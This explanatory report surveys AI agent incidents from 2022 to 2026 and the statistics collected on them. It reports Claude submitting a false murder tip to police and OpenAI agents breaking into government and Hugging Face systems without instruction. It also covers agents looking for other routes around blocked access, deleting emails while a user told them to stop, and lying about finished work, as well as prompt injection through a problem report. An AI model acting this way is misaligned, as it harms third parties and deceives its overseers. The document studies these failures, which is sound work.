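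On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of these pages, on a police website about unsolved murders, had a form for the public to submit information.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message. Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Claude had not seen anyone, and the website did not contain a description of the killer.

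Cursor's support bot had also made up a plausible story when it lacked information, but a false murder tip could be more serious because it can mislead detectives or waste their time.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, sign up for or log in to websites, give out personal data or send anything destructive. These instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Any such list will leave something out, and a person would hardly need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. A more complete list might not have been enough either. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate case in which Claude submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before that step.

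The police website flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. "Minimal impact" is therefore a fair description of the result, which was due to the police's filter and not to anything Anthropic did. The police had reason to take the incident more seriously, since they said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

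Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. This protects third-party websites during those tests, but probably makes some of the tests less realistic, since agents in normal use work on the live web. Southern (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the actions occurred in both tests and internal use, but Anthropic cut off web access only for the tests.

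### Delays in telling the websites' owners

Officials from both governments complained about how long they had waited to hear what had happened. Albanese said he had expressed his disappointment to OpenAI, which had taken nearly three months to reveal the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Philadelphia's police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The delay was actually longer, since Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

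| Website | Agent acted | Owner notified | Days between | Notified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Education | 17 June | 25 September | 100 | Transluce |
| Medicare statistics | 19 June | 10 September | 83 | OpenAI |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October | 81 | Anthropic |

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but the second is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then that a government server had a serious flaw. The flaw was still there when Services Australia's staff checked in mid-September, so another intruder could have used it in the meantime.

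OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the news, emailing Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" at an address the agency keeps for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several days confirming the flaw, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. By then some officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

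Services Australia's delay was short compared with OpenAI's, or with the 39 days that Cline left Khan's report unanswered. But the agency had apparently not noticed the intrusion on its own, and might never have learned of it if OpenAI had not reviewed its old records. The US Department of Education depended even more on luck, because the researchers who alerted it had found the evidence in a foreign web archive.

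## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares eleven of the main cases, in date order. Five had an attacker. In the two cases from June and July 2026, AI agents broke in without anyone telling them to.

| Case | Attacker | Misplaced trust | Authority | Who noticed, and how soon | Realised harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | No | Possibly a faulty prewritten reply | Answering customers | The customer. The airline admitted the error after about three months | One passenger overpaid by about $650 | The airline said it would update the chatbot |
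| New York's chatbot, 2023–2026 | No | The model's own inferences about the law | Answering the public | Journalists, within six months of the launch | None documented | Stronger warnings, a newer model, then closure |
| Google's AI summaries, from 2024 | Usually no | Jokes and planted claims on web pages | Answering above search results | Users, soon after the launch | An alleged $1.3 million fraud | Less use of satire and forum posts |
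| Replit's agent, July 2025 | No | A database shared by testing and live use | Changing live data | The user, after an unknown delay | A demo app lost real data, later recovered | Separate databases |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Yes | Code proposed by a stranger | Changing the product's code | Probably Amazon's developers, after five days | None known | Better protection for tokens |
| Drift, August 2025 | Yes | Genuine tokens in a thief's hands | Reading customer records | Apparently Salesloft and Salesforce, within 12 days | Data stolen from at least 22 companies | Tokens revoked |
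| Claude espionage campaign, September 2025 | Yes | Hackers' claim to be security testers | Running hacking tools | Anthropic, after an unknown delay | A handful of organisations breached | Accounts banned, detection expanded |
| Cline, February 2026 | Yes | The title of a public problem report | Running commands | A researcher, 47 days before the bad release, and a security company 14 minutes after it | An unwanted program on some computers | Assistant removed, short-lived credentials |
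| Trivy, March 2026 | Yes | Credentials that should have stopped working | Publishing to all users | Trivy's team, within about three hours | Users' credentials stolen, total unknown | Credentials reset, tighter control of publishing |
| Australia's Medicare website, June 2026 | No | Instructions sent without a password | Using the open internet | OpenAI, up to 54 days later | A file left on the server, no known loss of personal data | A government taskforce |
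| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | A stolen credential | Administrator access to several systems | Hugging Face, within 58 hours | Private code and credentials copied | Credentials replaced, faster alerts |

The harm depended more on what the software could access than on how badly a model behaved. New York's chatbot gave illegal advice, but the advice could cause harm only if someone acted on it. The thefts through Drift affected many companies even though no model made a mistake.

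Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 72 incidents in their catalogue that caused harm in real use. In 23 of them, the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount. In another 21, it took a drastic step without the confirmation or limit that a person would normally face. AI models assigned these causes. When one model relabelled the incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same cause in 55 of the 72, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

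Customers, journalists and users discovered the wrong answers, because the operator's software processes a wrong answer like any other reply and raises no alarm. Companies noticed more of the break-ins themselves, because an intruder usually leaves traces, such as an unfamiliar login or a software release without proof of origin.

The most convincing fixes, such as Replit's separate databases, limited what the software could access. Warnings and written rules worked only if a user or a model followed them.

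### Language-model failures and ordinary ones

If each product had used ordinary software instead of a language model, the thefts through Drift and Trivy and the break-in at Amazon would have happened in the same way. Air Canada's chatbot probably had no language model.

Other failures do require an AI model. An ordinary program would not infer from a page about tax reporting that employers may keep tips, obey a sentence in a stranger's problem report, or believe a hacker who claimed to be a security tester. When an ordinary program can't open a file, it normally stops with an error, whereas some of OpenAI's agents looked for another way to get access.

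At Cline, Replit and Hugging Face, a language model set off each incident, and an ordinary weakness, such as a credential that gave access to too many systems, made it damaging. Correcting that weakness would have prevented or limited the damage even if the model had behaved the same way.

AI still made a difference in these cases. Most of the agents' attempts inside Hugging Face failed, and a human intruder might have given up before finding the weakness.

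Ignored reports and late disclosure are ordinary failures too. The novelty of AI may partly explain some delays, such as Microsoft's slow repair of EchoLeak, but not why nobody at Cline acted on a researcher's report or why OpenAI took so long to tell Services Australia about the intrusion.

### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

Well-known cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, because an incident has to be unusual, harmful or well documented to become well known. The Agent Incident Registry covers many more cases. Kumar and colleagues compiled it by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, research papers, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

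A record can cover a single event, a flaw or a whole campaign, so an attack with thousands of victims counts once, as does the deletion of one folder. A flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of harm.

The registry excludes deepfakes, biased answers and disputes over training data. It includes 36 records in which a person acted on an AI's output, and 44 about physical machines that don't use generative AI. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the check could catch mistakes but is not evidence that two people working independently would classify the incidents the same way.

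The records divide into four classes according to how the event came to light:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

These shares mostly reflect what people choose to report. The 1% does not mean that responsibly disclosed flaws are harmless, because researchers disclose them so that companies can fix them before anyone gets hurt. Likewise, the 84% does not mean that most attacks succeed, because companies rarely report the ones their safeguards stopped.

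The five harmful disclosures and demonstrations are borderline cases. In one, someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a package, which closely matches what happened at Cline. Another was a research demonstration that got more than 30,000 genuine downloads, and companies used it in their own code.

### Why 38% is not a failure rate

The overall share of 38% depends on how many records of each class the registry contains. If researchers published 200 more demonstrations next month and none of them hurt anyone, the share would fall to 184 of 687, or 27%, even though no agent had become safer.

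The share of records with realised harm also depends on which records one includes. It is 24% among the 336 records where a generative AI system itself took the action. A single research website supplied 75 of those records. Without the ten largest sources, the share rises to 40%.

A failure rate needs a count of all the occasions on which the failure could have happened:

failure rate = uses that caused harm ÷ all uses of the same kind in the same period

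For an agent like Replit's, the second number would be every session in which an agent could reach a live database, including those in which nothing went wrong. The companies that sell agents could count these sessions, but outsiders can't. Dividing by deployments would instead show what share of the organisations that run such an agent suffer harm in a given year. Either calculation also needs a complete count of the harmful cases, and the registry contains only the disclosed ones.

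Rates are easier to calculate for tests. Oumi could give an error rate for Google's summaries because it knew how many questions it had asked. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviewed 122 runs after an incident in its own tests and found that agents had misbehaved in 10 of them, or 8%. That rate applies to those tests and not to agents in ordinary use.

The mix of sources can also distort comparisons within the registry. In the same 336 records, harm was realised in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap can't be attributed to autonomy alone, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for this difference, the shares for the four levels of autonomy ranged only from 34% to 45%, with no steady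 rise. Some of the groups contain just one or two records, so the adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless.

### What the catalogues miss

No single catalogue comes close to covering all reported incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection. The first had 16 such incidents and the second had 20, but only six appeared in both. Both collections rely mainly on published reports, so they probably miss incidents that nobody wrote about.

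The reports also leave out details that would help prevent similar incidents. For 390 of the 487 records in the registry, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard worked. The registry therefore can't show which safeguards are effective, no matter how many incidents its compilers add.

Counts by company can also be misleading. In the Texas A&M catalogue, Wang and colleagues linked 53 incidents to Anthropic's products, 50 to OpenAI's, 22 to Google's and 11 to Microsoft's. They think the counts probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The two highest totals also include incidents from the companies' own tests, which a more secretive company might never have published.

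### How first reports go wrong

Wang and colleagues had AI agents check their 253 incident records against the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account or a security advisory. The agents confirmed 168 records as they stood and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

About 30% of the records needed correction, but this figure doesn't measure how often journalists make errors. Other AI agents had found the reports and may have made some of the mistakes. A company's account of its own failure can also be wrong, and a correction based on it would then introduce an error.

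One of the two contradicted records concerned the Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige*. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the fully edited season a month before its premiere. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the production company had supposedly given the agent access to the server that held the material. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI.

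Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim that an AI agent had deleted a TV show's edit as disputed the same day. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* included "reportedly" but blamed an agent. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and found that a person had made the mistake and no AI was involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the show again, and the premiere moved to 2027.

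TV4 investigated its own programme, so its finding isn't independent. It is still better evidence than the unnamed sources' account, which no published evidence supports. The story was believable because AI agents had deleted data elsewhere, including at Replit. An editor who has read about several such cases may well ask fewer questions about the next one.

In the main cases, mistaken news reports tended to exaggerate the harm or the part AI played. Some, for example, counted all the targets of the espionage campaign as victims. Companies' early statements tended to err in the other direction, as when AWS implied that the code planted in its assistant had never reached users. Knowing who made a claim therefore gives some idea of which way it might be wrong.

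### Nearly 700 cases collected from X

In March 2026 many news outlets reported that researchers had found nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions. The number comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. The paper counted 698 "scheming-related incidents", a category wider than disobedience. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants. The total also includes incidents that met only one part of this definition, such as agents openly breaking a rule or lying about having finished a job.

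The researchers collected posts from the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested scheming or an alarmed reaction, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. They narrowed the results in four steps:

1. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.
2. A fast, cheap language model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
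3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Most of the evidence is modest. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, meaning that a scheming-related explanation seemed more likely than an innocent one, but the evidence was incomplete, the behaviour was minor or there was some reason to doubt the post. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

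To test the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts rate 52 posts. Claude agreed with the experts' joint ratings slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. But the researchers had deliberately included clear examples among the 52. In the real collection, only about one screened post in 200 scored high enough to count. At that rate, if Claude wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be errors. Some screenshots could also be fake, and the researchers checked the background of only some cases.

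Scheming is also hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction. One example from Shaffer Shane and colleagues is an OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. This appears to be the agent in the Texas A&M catalogue that had lost its original instruction. If so, it is a poor example of an AI pursuing its own goals, although the user lost emails either way. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited ability may better explain many of the most harmful cases in their collection.

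The study supports the claim that such behaviour happens in everyday use and not only in experiments. It contains many examples of agents getting around restrictions or inventing results, which other researchers can try to reproduce. It can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many conversations and tasks went normally. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than 698, since most people don't post their problems on X and many employees may not share their work.

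The study's evidence of an increase is stronger but still ambiguous. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose only by a factor of 1.7, so more discussion of the subject can't easily explain the whole increase. More use of agents could explain it, because several popular ones, including OpenClaw, came out during those five months. If agents were doing five times as much work by the end, an unchanged rate of misbehaviour would produce about the same rise.

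The number of incidents also depends on who is counting. The OECD's monitor recorded the entire study of 698 cases as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. Its software labelled almost every listed news story about the study an "incident", meaning that harm had occurred, but labelled one a "hazard" on the grounds that nobody had reported direct harm, although all the stories concerned the same cases.

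The project continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. It counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice the figure for June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) put the total for the year so far at more than 1,600. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The observatory finds more partly because it can count an incident on the basis of a social media screenshot alone. Also in July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the publicity may have prompted more people to post about their own agents.
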